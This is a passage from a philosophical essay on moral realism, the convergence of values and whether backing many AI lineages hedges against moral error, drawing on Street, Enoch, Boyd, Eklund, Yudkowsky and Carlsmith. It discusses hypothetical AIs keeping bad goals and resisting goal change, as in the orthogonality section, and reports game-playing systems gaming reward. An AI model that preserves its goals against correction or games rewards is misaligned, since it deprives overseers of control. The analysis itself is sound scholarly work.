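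This insurance doesn't depend much on the lineages having different values. If all good reflection reaches the same moral conclusions, twelve lineages that start with the same values and reflect separately should do about as well as twelve that start with very different ones, unless their shared values make them all likely to get stuck in the same way.

Different ways of reasoning might be more useful. Bentham's Bulldog describes a plan by the researcher Carl Shulman to train several superintelligences that differ in traits such as how much they trust intuitions or favor simplicity. People would test them on questions with checkable answers, in fields such as mathematics and forecasting, then ask the best performer the moral questions. The plan would fail if good reasoning about ethics differed too much from good reasoning about forecasting. If it worked, the other systems would not need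 to keep any resources.

### Finding the truth, believing it and acting on it

Moral truth draws minds together in practice only if each mind finds it, believes it and acts on it. If 80% of the minds that reach each step complete it, only about half of all minds complete all three.

Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. Evolution favoured general reasoning rather than skill at philosophy, yet people seem to have learned some philosophical truths, so AIs might too. Sceptics draw a more pessimistic conclusion from the evolutionary origins of moral beliefs. Superintelligence could also correct the factual errors and bad logic behind many moral disputes. But reasoning may only make a mind's beliefs consistent with one another, in which case a mind that started from the wrong intuitions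 would end up with consistent but false beliefs.

Past moral progress may also have relied on victims speaking up for themselves, which won't always happen. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that groups who suffered discrimination could protest and persuade others. Chickens cannot, and people kill about 200 million of them a day. Digital minds might never complain either, if their designers made them enjoy servitude that was nevertheless bad.

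Even if realism is true, people may not accept the moral truth or act on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the correct moral view may well strike people as strange and even alien. If internalism is right, people may prefer not to learn a truth that would motivate them to act against their own interests, much as many avoid lectures about how much they should give to charity. They might also choose AI advisers that never question their basic outlook, as politicians do with human advisers. If externalism is right, people can accept the truth and ignore it, like someone who agrees they ought to give to charity but doesn't. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore think realism makes shared moral beliefs more likely but doesn't ensure that anyone acts on them.

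Their examples involve people with interests to protect, but an AI lineage need not be like them. A lineage motivated by the good as such would want to know if it was wrong, so it would have no reason to avoid unwelcome moral discoveries. *Value Convergence Through Rational Inquiry*, a post on LessWrong, makes a related point that an AI with a goal such as promoting human flourishing has to find out what flourishing is, so inquiry can change what it tries to do.

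But minds like these converge partly because their designers gave them a suitable goal. Moral truth might not influence a lineage whose designers gave it a different goal. Developers may also struggle to tell whether they have trained a system to pursue whatever is best or only the particular things that earned it approval in training.

### Can a very intelligent mind keep a bad goal?

Even great intelligence may not guarantee the right motivation. According to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. In Bostrom's best-known example, a superintelligence wants only to make as many paperclips as possible.

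Some realists think this view of intelligence is wrong. According to *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false*, another LessWrong post, intelligent minds tend to have true beliefs, including moral ones, which constrain their goals. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that if humans can reconsider whether their goals are sensible, a superintelligence should be able to as well. Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to what matters morally and learning to respond to the rest of the world may depend on each other, and cites evidence of cognitive deficits in psychopaths.

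In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung replies that these arguments concern ability. A superintelligence devoted to paperclips could write superb ethics papers without wanting to act on them. Changing its goal would normally lead to fewer paperclips, so its current goal gives it a reason not to change. Häggström (2021) also defends the standard argument for AI risk against Müller and Cannon.

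Internalism, the view that moral judgement necessarily motivates, seems to offer realists a way around this reply. If there are moral truths that a mind can know, a superintelligence would know them, and under internalism it would have some motivation to act on them. Häggström raised this possibility in 2018. Its premises are fairly popular among specialists. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards realism, while 41% favoured internalism and 45% externalism.

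Dung answers that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. Internalists can accept that a machine could say killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips, as long as they deny that it sincerely judged killing to be wrong. Denying this would not make the machine any less dangerous. *The domain of orthogonality* quotes a passage in which Bostrom allows for a similar case, where an agent could be flawless at choosing means to its ends and still lack some faculty it would need to grasp moral facts fully.

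Dung also appeals to reinforcement learning, a method in which a system learns to earn as much reward as possible under rules that its developers choose. Developers can train capable systems on almost any such rules, and some game-playing systems have learned to collect points by moving in circles indefinitely. Dung leaves open whether the much broader abilities of a superintelligence could develop whatever the rules.

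The orthogonality thesis is about which minds could exist, whereas p in the auction model depends on which minds are likely to exist. The thesis could be true even if Railton is right and nearly every superintelligence would be moral by default. It therefore rules out a guarantee that one lineage is enough, but showing that p is low requires separate evidence about how training shapes goals.

### Would lasting disagreement disprove moral realism?

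Some realists think their view can be true only if ideal reasoners would converge on the same moral views. Suppose two AI lineages know every relevant non-moral fact, reason well, revise their views when they get new evidence, and still disagree about the copies. Hassan, in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, calls such disagreement fundamental and lists many philosophers who hold that it would refute moral realism. A single case, such as whether to give 20% or 30% of one's salary to charity, would not be enough. But if ideal reasoners disagreed widely, it would be hard to explain what the truth was and why so many of them had missed it.

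Scientists who disagree usually agree about which experiment would settle the matter, but people in a moral dispute often have no such method. As Baumann explains, Parfit thought we cannot rationally keep a belief when equally well-placed people reject it and we have no reason to think ourselves more likely to be right. This may be why he tried so hard to show that the rival moral theories agree.

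Other philosophers deny that realism needs convergence. *An Alternative to Relativism* defends "divergentism", the view that a moral belief can be true for everyone even though disagreement about it could survive ideal conditions. In *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, Enoch argues that disagreement does not undermine robust realism, the view that there are perfectly objective moral truths that cannot be reduced to natural ones. Smith agrees that a realist can reject convergence. But he thinks this position does not suit anyone who believes that moral facts give all agents reasons to act regardless of their desires, because facts hidden even from ideal reasoners could not guide anyone.

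Hassan challenges the inference from moral agreement to realism. The philosopher Michael Huemer argues that if divergence would count against realism, then convergence, such as the spread of liberal values over the centuries, must count in its favour. Hassan replies that people can come to agree for reasons unrelated to truth. A charming speaker may win them over, a ruler may tax or punish those with different norms, and dissenters may be afraid to stand out. In a 1930s experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif, people in a dark room described a spot of light that appeared to move. Their reports differed widely at first but grew more alike when they had to give them in front of a group.

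Hassan's argument covers agreement among ordinary people, and he is only guardedly sceptical about agreement among moral philosophers. If he is right, a realist who cites past agreement also has to show that good arguments produced it. Lasting disagreement among excellent reasoners would be harder to interpret. It could mean that there is no objective moral truth, or that there is one but some of them cannot reach it. If some lineages could not reach the truth, realism could be true with p far below 1, and choosing a single lineage would again be risky.

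## Does diversity help if moral facts exist but minds do not converge on them?

Suppose there is a correct answer about whether it would be bad to fill a galaxy with copies of a single happy mind, but careful reflection leads different minds to different answers. Diversity looks most useful as a hedge in this case. A planner who backs only one lineage may well choose a mistaken one, and can't count on reflection to correct it. Backing twelve gives the planner eleven more chances of including a lineage with the right values.

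But extra chances add little if each one is very unlikely to succeed. Supporters of the hedge therefore need a reason to think lineages would reach the right values fairly often, even though reflection doesn't reliably lead there. A well-known argument about human evolution suggests that such a reason may be hard to find.

### Street's Darwinian dilemma

The philosopher Sharon Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that realists cannot explain how evolved creatures could have come to know moral truths. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

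1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value.
2. Either this influence has no relation to the moral truth, or it has some relation.
3. If it has none, most of our judgements about value are probably false.
4. If it has some, our ancestors must have left more descendants because they grasped moral truths, which is a poor scientific explanation.
5. Realists must therefore accept either widespread error or bad science.

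Street supports step 1 by pointing to judgements that people make in almost every culture, such as that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, or should repay a good turn. Creatures could in principle judge the opposite, but any that saw danger as a reason to approach, or kinship as a reason to attack, would soon have died out. Selection probably worked on something simpler than full judgements. Chimpanzees seem to feel that a favour calls for a favour in return, and Street thinks such tendencies shaped our considered views. If humans had evolved more like lions, whose males often kill cubs that are not their own, human morality would probably have been very different, even after reflection.

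According to step 3, we are like people who set out for Bermuda and let the wind and tides carry the boat. They might arrive, but only by luck. Street argues that reflection does not solve this problem, because people can test a value judgement only against their other value judgements and the non-moral facts. If natural selection distorted the whole set of value judgements, people who reflect are only checking some mistaken judgements against others.

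For step 4, Street compares two explanations of why parents think they should care for their children. On the "tracking account", the judgement is true, and grasping such truths helped our ancestors reproduce. On the "adaptive link account", parents who made the judgement looked after their children, so more of the children survived. This second account works just as well if the judgement is false. A true belief about a nearby predator is useful because the predator might eat you, but it is much less clear how an independent moral truth could help or harm anyone who failed to notice it. The tracking account also has trouble explaining the widespread tendency to favour one's own group, which many people now think is a mistake.

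A realist could answer that moral knowledge, like astrophysics, is a by-product of some other ability. Street thinks that grasping independent moral truths would take a highly specialised ability, which is no more likely than an eye to arise by accident. Her argument is weaker if good general reasoning is enough to grasp them, as Bentham's Bulldog hopes it will be for AIs. But general reasoning still needs moral premises to start from, and Street's dilemma is about where those premises come from.

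Street concludes that we should give up realism and hold that moral truth depends on our attitudes. A realist could instead accept that most of our moral beliefs are false. That realist would still believe there is a right answer about the copies, but would have little hope that any particular mind had found it.

### Training in place of natural selection

Developers train an AI system by repeatedly adjusting it to score better, often as judged by human raters. Competition then favours lineages that attract users, money and computing power. These processes differ from natural selection in many ways, but Street's question still applies: what relation, if any, do the values they favour have to the moral truth?

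An adaptive link account is easy to give here too. A system that expresses concern for honesty scores well because the raters approve of that concern, and it would score just as well if they were wrong about honesty. A lineage whose members think its growth is very important will probably grow faster than one whose members don't, whether or not the growth does any good.

The raters' own values come partly from natural selection. In Street's comparison, developers who train AIs on those raters' judgments would be steering new boats towards the beach where their own boat happened to wash up. If every company does this, a hundred AIs could share the same moral errors. Companies with very different training methods might produce AIs with more varied values, which would give the planner more independent chances that at least one is right. It would not make any one AI more likely to track the moral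 facts.

Developers might try to avoid relying on their own values by building an AI to follow whatever moral theory is true. Dale and Saad consider this option in their paper on evolutionary debunking arguments, which include Street's. They point out that choosing this target is itself a normative judgement, so an argument that discredits all our normative judgements would discredit that one too.

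Dale and Saad stress that such sweeping arguments are very controversial. Other debunking arguments challenge only some of our values. For example, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution undercuts egoistic values but not a concern for everyone's good. If a modest argument of this kind is right, a planner could drop the discredited starting points and have a better chance with those that remain.

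Dale and Saad warn that a debunking argument might also lead an AI to revise its values, even if the argument is unsound. Lineages exposed to the same philosophy could then all abandon good values at about the same time, so having twelve of them would provide little protection.

### The chance of success has to be moderate

Suppose selection is unrelated to the moral truth, and each lineage is equally likely to end up with any of a million coherent value systems, exactly one of which is right. Then p, the chance that a given lineage has the right values, is one in a million. A dozen lineages would almost certainly all be wrong, and even an unlimited number would help very little if rivals were much more common than one in a million.

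If selection tracks the moral truth closely, most lineages would end up with similar, correct values, and few would be needed. In the earlier example where 95% of lineages were right, adding more raised expected value only from 0.95 to 0.97.

Supporters of the hedge have to think that moral knowledge is hard enough to reach that any one lineage will probably go wrong, but not so hard that a dozen would all go wrong. These beliefs are in serious tension, because most reasons for pessimism about one lineage are also reasons for pessimism about the rest.

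The tension remains if a planner is unsure which possibility is real. Suppose the planner gives even odds to close tracking, with the figures above, and to no relation, which would leave practically no lineage right. One lineage has an expected value of about 0.475, and a dozen have about 0.485. A planner who treated the lineages as independent, each with a 47.5% chance of being right, would wrongly expect about 0.97 from the dozen, because nearly all of them would be right or nearly all would be wrong, depending on whether selection tracks the moral facts.

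Diversity therefore works as a hedge only if there is a real but loose connection between the values that selection favours and the values that are right. One reply to Street proposes such a connection.

### Enoch's third factor

In *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, Enoch (2010) explains the match between our normative beliefs and independent normative truths by what he calls a pre-established harmony. A third factor connects moral truths with our moral beliefs, though the truths didn't cause the beliefs and the beliefs didn't make the truths true. Similarly, two clocks can show the same time because somebody set them both.

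The third factor is survival, or whatever else evolution can be said to aim at. Suppose survival is at least somewhat good, usually better than death. Natural selection gave our ancestors values that helped them survive. Many of those values would then be roughly right, even though their being true didn't help anyone survive. Enoch can therefore accept Street's adaptive link account and still say we know something about morality.

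Enoch needs only a weak connection between moral beliefs and moral facts, since realists don't think people are especially good at ethics. People could improve on a modest start by removing inconsistencies and drawing analogies. Enoch admits that some luck remains, because evolution might have favored something that wasn't good. But he thinks it is progress to replace many coincidences, one for each true moral belief, with a single one.

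Horn, in *Evolution and the Epistemological Challenge to Moral Realism*, objects that Enoch's assumption that survival is somewhat good is too weak to explain why our moral system is close to the truth and others are not. An indefinite number of coherent moral systems give survival some value, and many of them differ wildly from ours. For example, someone could agree that survival is somewhat good but hold that the beauty of nature matters so much more that we should all die to protect it.

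The lack of convergence is a problem for realists, but it partly helps the case for hedging. Diversity is useful when a connection between moral facts and minds' values rules out many value systems but leaves plenty of others. Suppose the connection raises the share of lineages with the right values to 1 in 20, with an equal share of rivals and the rest easygoers. A single lineage then has an expected value of 0.05, and a dozen independent ones have 0.36.

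Horn also objects that Enoch's reply is circular. It relies on the moral belief that survival is good, when the reliability of our moral beliefs is what's in doubt. Horn imagines someone who discovers that a cult leader has brainwashed them with supernatural beliefs drawn from drug-induced visions. They can't find out whether the visions are reliable by checking them against their own supernatural beliefs, because those beliefs came from the visions.

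This objection weakens the case for moral knowledge more than the case for the hedge. A lineage with the right values would do good things with a galaxy whether or not its beliefs were justified. But a planner still has to estimate how likely a lineage is to have the right values. Anyone who puts the odds at 1 in 20, rather than 1 in a million, is probably relying on a sense of which values are plausible, and Horn's point applies to that sense too.

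### Would the same link hold for AIs?

Enoch's argument is about creatures like us. He allows that the survival of some very evil creature might be bad. An AI lineage that survived by crowding out everything else might be that evil, or its survival might have no value of its own if none of its members were conscious. Competition would still favour the belief that the lineage's growth was good, but Enoch's argument gives no reason to think this belief would be even roughly true.

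Horn, on behalf of utilitarians, describes a more specific link through pain and pleasure. If pain is bad, natural selection would have favored creatures that think so, because pain usually signals damage to the body. Street disputes this even for humans. After certain drugs or operations, some patients report having the same sensation as before but no longer minding it, and she argues that the badness of pain depends on minding it. For AIs, the link may not exist. A system might feel nothing, and even if it did feel something, there is no obvious reason a low training score should hurt.

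Human approval is probably the best candidate for a third factor in AI. If people tend to approve of what is good, and training rewards what people approve of, then training would indirectly make AI values partly right. That is much better than choosing values at random. But the AI would also inherit human errors and might add its own.

This kind of link can also break when circumstances change. Horn gives the example of our taste for sugar and fat, which helped our ancestors when food was scarce but now makes many people ill. Traits that went with good conduct when an AI was answering people's questions might have quite different effects once it was deciding what to do with a galaxy.

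Human approval would pull all the lineages in the same direction wherever people have clear views, as they do about torture or theft. The lineages would differ mostly where human approval gives little guidance, as with the judgement about the copies. Enoch's third factor would therefore be weakest where the lineages disagreed and the planner most needed one of them to be right.

Even a weak pull towards the good could be valuable if lineages can make binding agreements. Forethought models actors who each get one unit of value from every unit of resources they spend on their own projects, and a smaller amount, *m*, from every unit that anyone spends on a shared good. If *m* is 0.1, an actor deciding alone spends everything on its own projects. But if twelve actors with equal resources each pledge one unit to the shared good, each gets 1.2 units of value instead of 1. Such a deal benefits every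 actor when the number of actors exceeds 1/*m*.

If the weak shared preference is for what is really good, twelve lineages with mostly mistaken values could agree to do the right thing, even though none of them would do it alone. This works even if every lineage wants all the resources it can get, when the auction gives no benefit. But the lineages' own projects need to differ. If the lineages came in pairs, and both members of each pair valued some narrower project at 0.8, each member would get 1.6 units if both funded that project instead. And if training had given all twelve a weak preference for something worthless, the same deal would not improve the outcome.

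### Lineages that want to do what is best

Developers might get a more useful kind of diversity by choosing lineages deliberately. Suppose they can ensure two of Forethought's three requirements for a bodhisattva, commitment and good reflection, but don't know which starting intuitions are right. Every lineage then wants to do whatever is good and reasons well, but one starts with the intuition that only happiness matters, another gives great weight to fairness, and a third cares about variety. If 1 in 5 of these starting points leads to the right values, p is 0.2, far from both zero and one.

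This seems to be the moderate chance that the hedge needs. But these lineages would not leave distant galaxies alone, because each wants to do as much good as possible by its own standards. Forethought notes that rivals, like bodhisattvas, tend to care about vast and distant resources. If every mistaken lineage is a rival and value is linear, expected value stays at 0.2 however many lineages there are.

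AI lineages have one great advantage over ordinary rivals because a good moral argument can change what they do. If one lineage with the right view could persuade all the others, twelve independent lineages would have an expected value of about 0.93.

Persuasion can make this difference only if the right view is hard to find but easy to recognise, like the prime factors of a large number, which can take years to find but only a moment to check. If moral truths were easy to find, each lineage would find them alone, and if they were as hard to recognise as to find, a lineage that had them would not convince the others.

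Street's account of reflection gives some reason to doubt that moral truths are easy to recognise, because each lineage would judge a new view by the intuitions it already had. A lineage that cares only about happiness might reject the best argument for fairness for the same reason it never thought of that argument. But people do sometimes accept a moral point they had missed, and a lineage that was trying to do what is best would at least want to hear such a point.

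Supporters of an unusual view may need some resources of their own to develop it. Forethought points out that people without power might not be able to afford the superintelligent AI labour this takes. They might also depend on the goodwill of the powerful and so avoid pressing them too hard, or the powerful might ignore them. A sole ruler could end up surrounded by yes-men. Forethought expects most of the benefit from arguing with equals to come from increasing the number of powerholders from one to somewhere between ten and a hundred.

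This supports giving resources to several lineages while they are still working out what is right, but gives much less support to dividing them permanently. If the lineages eventually agree, any of them can use the resources well. If they never do, persuasion has failed and they are rivals again.

### Do the lineages mean the same thing by "good"?

Persuasion also requires the lineages to be talking about the same thing. Two people arguing about whether a bank is a good place for a picnic may find that one of them means a riverbank. Under an influential form of realism, the lineages could similarly use the same moral words to talk about different things.

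In his 1988 paper "How to Be a Moral Realist", the naturalist realist Richard Boyd argued that moral words refer to things in the world in much the same way as scientific words do. People used the word "water" for H₂O long before they knew any chemistry, because H₂O was what they were drinking and washing in. Similarly, on his view, "good" refers to whatever natural property causally regulates our use of the word. The blog post *Moral Twin Earth* (2011) gives the example of a society in which maximising happiness regulates praise and blame. In that society, "right" would refer to maximising happiness, even if its members had never heard of utilitarianism.

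This theory appeals to realists because even a society with many false moral beliefs could be talking about real goodness and gradually learning more about it.

In the early 1990s, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons raised an objection that adapts a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam. Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its lakes is a different chemical, XYZ. Its inhabitants use "water" to mean XYZ, so if we say "water is H₂O" and they say "water is not H₂O", we don't disagree.

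Horgan and Timmons then imagined Moral Twin Earth, where people use "good" and "right" much as we do, to praise, blame and decide how to act, but a different property regulates their use of these words. The property might be having good consequences on Earth and fulfilling certain duties on Moral Twin Earth. If Boyd's theory is right, when we say that an act is right and they say that it is wrong, both claims may be true because they are about different properties. Most people find this hard to believe, because the two societies clearly seem to disagree about what is right, whereas people on Earth and Twin Earth don't seem to disagree about water. Horgan and Timmons conclude that moral words don't get their meaning in the way Boyd thought.

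Among realist replies, *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002) argues that the story loses its force when someone fills in the details, and that anyone who takes its assumptions seriously has reason to revise their first reaction. Jorn Sonderholm tried to explain away the intuitions behind the argument, and Horgan and Timmons defended those intuitions in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*. According to *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, many philosophers think the objection is fatal to every naturalist theory it applies to.

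AI lineages could turn the thought experiment into a practical problem. A wellbeing lineage's use of "good" might respond to how well lives go, while a duty lineage's use might respond to whether anyone has broken a promise or violated a right. The wellbeing lineage might then call a galaxy of happy copies good, and the duty lineage might call it bad. On Boyd's theory, each may be right about the property its own word refers to. Both could be sincerely motivated by the good as such, reason perfectly and know all the facts, and still want the galaxy for different things. Neither could persuade the other by argument, because neither would have made a mistake.

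A planner would then have to measure success by what the planner means by "good". So p would be the chance that a lineage's word refers to the same property as the planner's and that the lineage has true beliefs about that property. Lineages that learn moral language from human writing probably start with human meanings. But if later generations learn mostly from what earlier generations wrote, a different property could come to regulate how they use the word. Its reference might shift over a few centuries without any generation saying anything false.

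Boyd accepted that different communities could use "good" to refer to different properties. Clarke-Doane (2026) explains in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* that Boyd thought this didn't threaten realism, because the facts about each property would still not depend on what anyone believed. That seems right about truth, but it doesn't help the planner much. Street refuses to call such a view genuinely realist, on the grounds that there is no standard independent of both communities for judging whose sense of "good" is better.

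If the intuition about Moral Twin Earth is correct instead, the two lineages disagree about the same subject, so at most one is right about the copies. Diversity might then protect against error again, but the planner would face Street's original problem of whether either lineage is likely to be right.

### Could rival concepts have equal authority?

Some realists hope that the world itself makes different speakers' moral words refer to the same thing. On this view, some properties are more "natural" than others, meaning that they mark real divisions in the world. Being gold is a more natural property than being either gold or a Tuesday. Words tend to refer to the more natural properties, so people with different beliefs and habits can still be talking about the same one. If goodness is such a property, the word "good" could refer to it in both lineages, and each could come to see that it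 had been wrong. Lineages motivated by the good as such would then be looking for the same thing, and p might be much higher.

The philosopher Matti Eklund asks whether there could be rival normative concepts that guide action just as ours do but apply to different things, and whether anything would make ours the right ones to use. Clarke-Doane cites an example from Eklund's book *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017) which suggests that naturalness would not make a concept the right one. Two communities have different concepts of "tasty", and one community's concept picks out a more natural property because all the food it likes contains a certain chemical element. It would be silly to conclude that this community has better taste. Likewise, the wellbeing lineage's word might pick out a more natural property than the duty lineage's without being a better guide to what anyone should do with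 a galaxy.

Clarke-Doane goes further and argues that knowing the moral facts would not settle what to do. Suppose we ought to kill one person to save five. Another community has a concept, ought-twin, that works like "ought" but applies to different acts, and we ought-twin not to kill the one. We could know both facts and still wonder what to do. Replying that we ought to do what we ought to do doesn't help, because we also ought-twin to do what we ought-twin to do. Learning which property our word refers to doesn't help either, because a fact about language is no reason to kill someone. Clarke-Doane thinks that only a decision or commitment can end the regress, which makes the practical question different from any question of fact.

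If Eklund's rival concepts are possible and have equal authority, the hedge loses its purpose even though moral facts exist. Assuming value is linear in resources, giving half the resources to each lineage would achieve half of what is good and half of what is good-twin. That might be a fair compromise or a way to keep the peace, but it would not be insurance, because giving everything to either lineage would not have been an error by any neutral standard.

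A realist who thinks that one concept has more authority than its rivals can still treat diversity as insurance against moral error. But the lineages can then go wrong in two ways, by having the wrong concept or by having false beliefs about what falls under the right one. Street's dilemma applies to both. It is hard to see how grasping moral truths could have helped our ancestors reproduce, and Street thinks it is even harder to see how they could have benefited from knowing which natural property goodness is.

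If 1 in 5 lineages has the right concept, and 1 in 5 of those forms the right beliefs, p falls to 0.04. If rivals are as common as right lineages and the rest are easygoers, a dozen independent lineages would still raise expected value to about 0.32. If all the mistaken lineages were rivals, expected value would stay at 0.04, and argument could help only the lineages that already had the right concept.

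## Can alien AI values be good if value depends on our attitudes?

If subjectivism is true and Ana asks whether an AI lineage would do something good with a galaxy, the answer depends on what Ana cares about. The lineage's approval of the result doesn't make it good in her sense of the word.

If value depends on a person's attitudes and only her present ones count, a lot of alien art and pleasure will be bad merely because it strikes her as ugly or pointless at first sight. If her idealised values count instead, meaning those she would hold after reflection, she could be wrong about the art. She could also be wrong to admire a civilisation of charming creatures who in fact feel nothing. Either way, an alien lineage (one whose values would still differ greatly from hers after both had reflected) adds value only where its aims or their side effects overlap with what she favours.

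The auction model can express this overlap as a number. Let *v* be the value, by Ana's standard, that an alien lineage gets out of a galaxy, as a fraction of what a lineage with Ana's own idealised values would get out of it. The model has so far assumed that *v* is zero for rivals. With overlap, the formula becomes:

value = (B + vR) / (B + R)

With one bodhisattva and three rivals, the future is worth 0.25 if v is zero and 0.55 if v is 0.4.

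A positive v doesn't by itself favour diversity. As long as v is below 1, Ana loses something whenever a galaxy goes to an alien lineage instead of one that shares her values. A high v makes hedging less urgent, because she loses less by backing the wrong lineage. Suppose every lineage wants all the galaxies and has a 10% chance of sharing her values. A single lineage then has an expected value of 0.1 if v is zero and 0.91 if v is 0.9, and adding more lineages changes neither figure. So an argument that alien values can be good may only be a reason to worry less about which lineage wins.

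### One missing value

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of superintelligent AI since the early 2000s, argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that a future without human values would contain almost nothing of worth. In the terms used here, v would be close to zero. He has no objection to strangeness, and would welcome a galactic civilisation whose pleasures and life stories he could never understand. But he thinks such a future would come about only if the minds that shaped it had inherited human values in detail. His argument runs roughly as follows:

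1. A worthwhile future depends on several different things that humans value.
2. Some of these matter so much that the future would be worth almost nothing without them, even with everything else in place.
3. They are accidents of human evolution, and most possible minds would not have them.
4. A powerful mind shapes the future to fit its own goals.
5. So if powerful minds do not inherit human values in detail, the future will almost certainly be worth almost nothing.

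Yudkowsky's best example is boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over. A lineage without it might inherit nearly everything else that humans care about, including joy, friendship and a love of truth. It would still explore at first, because any sensible planner tries some options before settling on one. After a billion experiences, the best might score 98 out of 100 by its own standards. If it expects that another billion would include nothing better than 98.1, and the search would use up resources, it will stop looking and replay the best experience until the end of time, because the millionth replay is as good to it as the first. A human might also give the first replay a 98, but would not give the millionth the same score.

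Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence with alien values would not notice a mistake, because by its own standards it has made none. His *In Praise of Boredom* argues that human boredom is only one way of exploring, so it need not be universal even if every successful mind needs to explore. Evolution may have given us boredom because exploring was useful, but we now want novelty for its own sake, just as people enjoy sex while using birth control. He thinks aliens that evolved might or might not have acquired something similar.

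Step 2 depends on how the parts of value combine. Suppose there are ten parts, and a lineage has nine in full but lacks the tenth. It achieves 0.9 of the possible value if the parts are averaged, but none if they are multiplied. Yudkowsky claims that there is more than one part whose loss alone would leave nothing of value, but he doesn't claim this of every part.

Boredom may not be one of those for everyone. Ben has no objection to a galaxy filled with copies of a single happy mind, and a future that replays the best experience forever is very similar. If he still felt this way after reflection, the lineage that never gets bored would be almost ideal by his standards.

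Steps 3 and 4 are also less secure for the AIs that companies actually build. In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith cites a reply by the researcher Katja Grace. Faces are "fragile" in Yudkowsky's sense, because a face without a nose no longer looks normal, yet AI systems that learn to generate faces hardly ever leave out the nose. A system that learns from a vast amount of human writing is similarly unlikely to miss that people get bored. But it can know this without caring about novelty itself, and developers may find a system's goals harder to check than pictures of faces.

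### Free parameters

Even a lineage with nothing missing could have slightly different values. In *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that anti-realism leaves moral views with many "free parameters", details that no independent moral fact could settle. Two hedonists may agree that only the quality of experiences matters, yet one might think calm contentment is best and the other the excitement of discovery. If realism were true, at most one would be right, and both could try to find out which. Without independent moral facts, they could still disagree after they finished reflecting, and neither would have made a mistake.

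A modest number of free parameters would make exact agreement rare. If two people have a 90% chance of agreeing on each of fifty independent parameters, they have only about a 0.5% chance of agreeing on all fifty.

This matters only if small disagreements lead to very different futures. According to Carlsmith, the closest thing to a formal argument that they do is a version of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. Two sets of values may imply the same answer to nearly every familiar choice, but a superintelligence maximising one set will search a far wider range of possibilities, where the two may diverge. The best outcome by one set could then be no better than a random outcome by the other.

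The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith quotes, compares moral theories to train lines in the San Francisco area. Several lines run together from Balboa Park to West Oakland, so it makes no difference which one a passenger takes. After that they split, and the Red Line goes to Richmond while the Green Line goes to Warm Springs. Similarly, utilitarians and religious believers agree that people should give to charity and not steal from the poor. But with unlimited power, the utilitarians might fill the universe with rats on heroin, while the believers might build giant cubes of semiprecious stone and sing praise inside them.

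Carlsmith doesn't regard this as a proof, because nobody has explained exactly when or why the two standards would diverge. But if the argument is right, diversity looks like a weak hedge. Carlsmith compares extra AI value systems to poorly aimed darts, which are unlikely to hit a very small target however many people throw. Making the AIs' values more complex wouldn't help much, since nearly all of the enormous number of complex value systems differ from ours. One lineage might fill its galaxies with staples, another with thumbtacks and a third with paperclips. Carlsmith grants that this may be better than paperclips alone, but wonders by how much.

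### Would other people's values be any better?

Nothing in the argument from small differences is specific to AI. Carlsmith asks what happens when people apply it to one another.

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares expect an advanced AI to begin with conflicting impulses, then resolve the conflicts in a way that depends on accidental details of how it thinks. They point out that an AI can correct a false belief about the world when its predictions fail, but that nothing similar corrects a consistent set of goals. Carlsmith replies that humans also have conflicting impulses, and that if anti-realism is true, nothing corrects human goals either. Humans have more in common with one another than with AIs, but nobody has shown that they have enough in common to resolve their conflicting impulses in similar ways.

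People disagree about some of Yudkowsky's examples of worthless futures. Carlsmith has friends who would be happy to repeat the best experience forever, or to have wonderful experiences that correspond to nothing real. If they would still think so after reflection, their ideal future would be worthless by Yudkowsky's standards. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, have much in common with negative utilitarians, who care only about preventing suffering. But with complete control over the universe, classical utilitarians would fill it with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. Even two classical utilitarians might settle on slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure, which Carlsmith calls hedonium-1 and hedonium-2. Each would then see the other's universe much as Yudkowsky sees a universe of paperclips.

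Carlsmith follows this reasoning to an absurd conclusion. If every small difference in values is fatal, Ana can trust only her present self with the future. She can't even trust herself next year, because by then something as minor as reading a good book may have shifted her values a little.

Carlsmith thinks plenty of humans would do far better than paperclips. People's values might converge after reflection, or people might want only a limited amount for themselves and then turn to more impartial goals. But Carlsmith calls both ideas convenient empirical claims that still need a defence. If the second is true, we would also need to ask whether developers could give AIs goals that are just as easy to satisfy.

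One reader of the essay objected that this reasoning would condemn ordinary population growth. Every new person has slightly different values and reduces everyone else's share of power, yet few people would prefer a world of 800 million to a world of 8 billion for that reason. This is a good objection to treating everyone with different values as a threat, but it is weaker when applied to distant galaxies. People mostly live well alongside others whose values differ because, as Carlsmith notes, nobody is powerful enough to remake the world to suit themselves. People with a galaxy of their own could remake it to suit themselves.

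Anyone who would trust most humans with a galaxy therefore has to think that v can be fairly high despite small differences in values. They can still exclude many AIs, but they need a reason to think that those AIs' values differ from their own in worse ways than other people's do. Someone who thinks that small differences make v very low would have to count nearly all of humanity as rivals, and would have to see a future under human control as almost as bad as one under AI control.

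### Giving others what they want

A person's own values can include concern for what others want. If Ana wants other beings to get what they want, she has a reason to be glad that an alien lineage likes its galaxy, even if she would never have chosen it herself.

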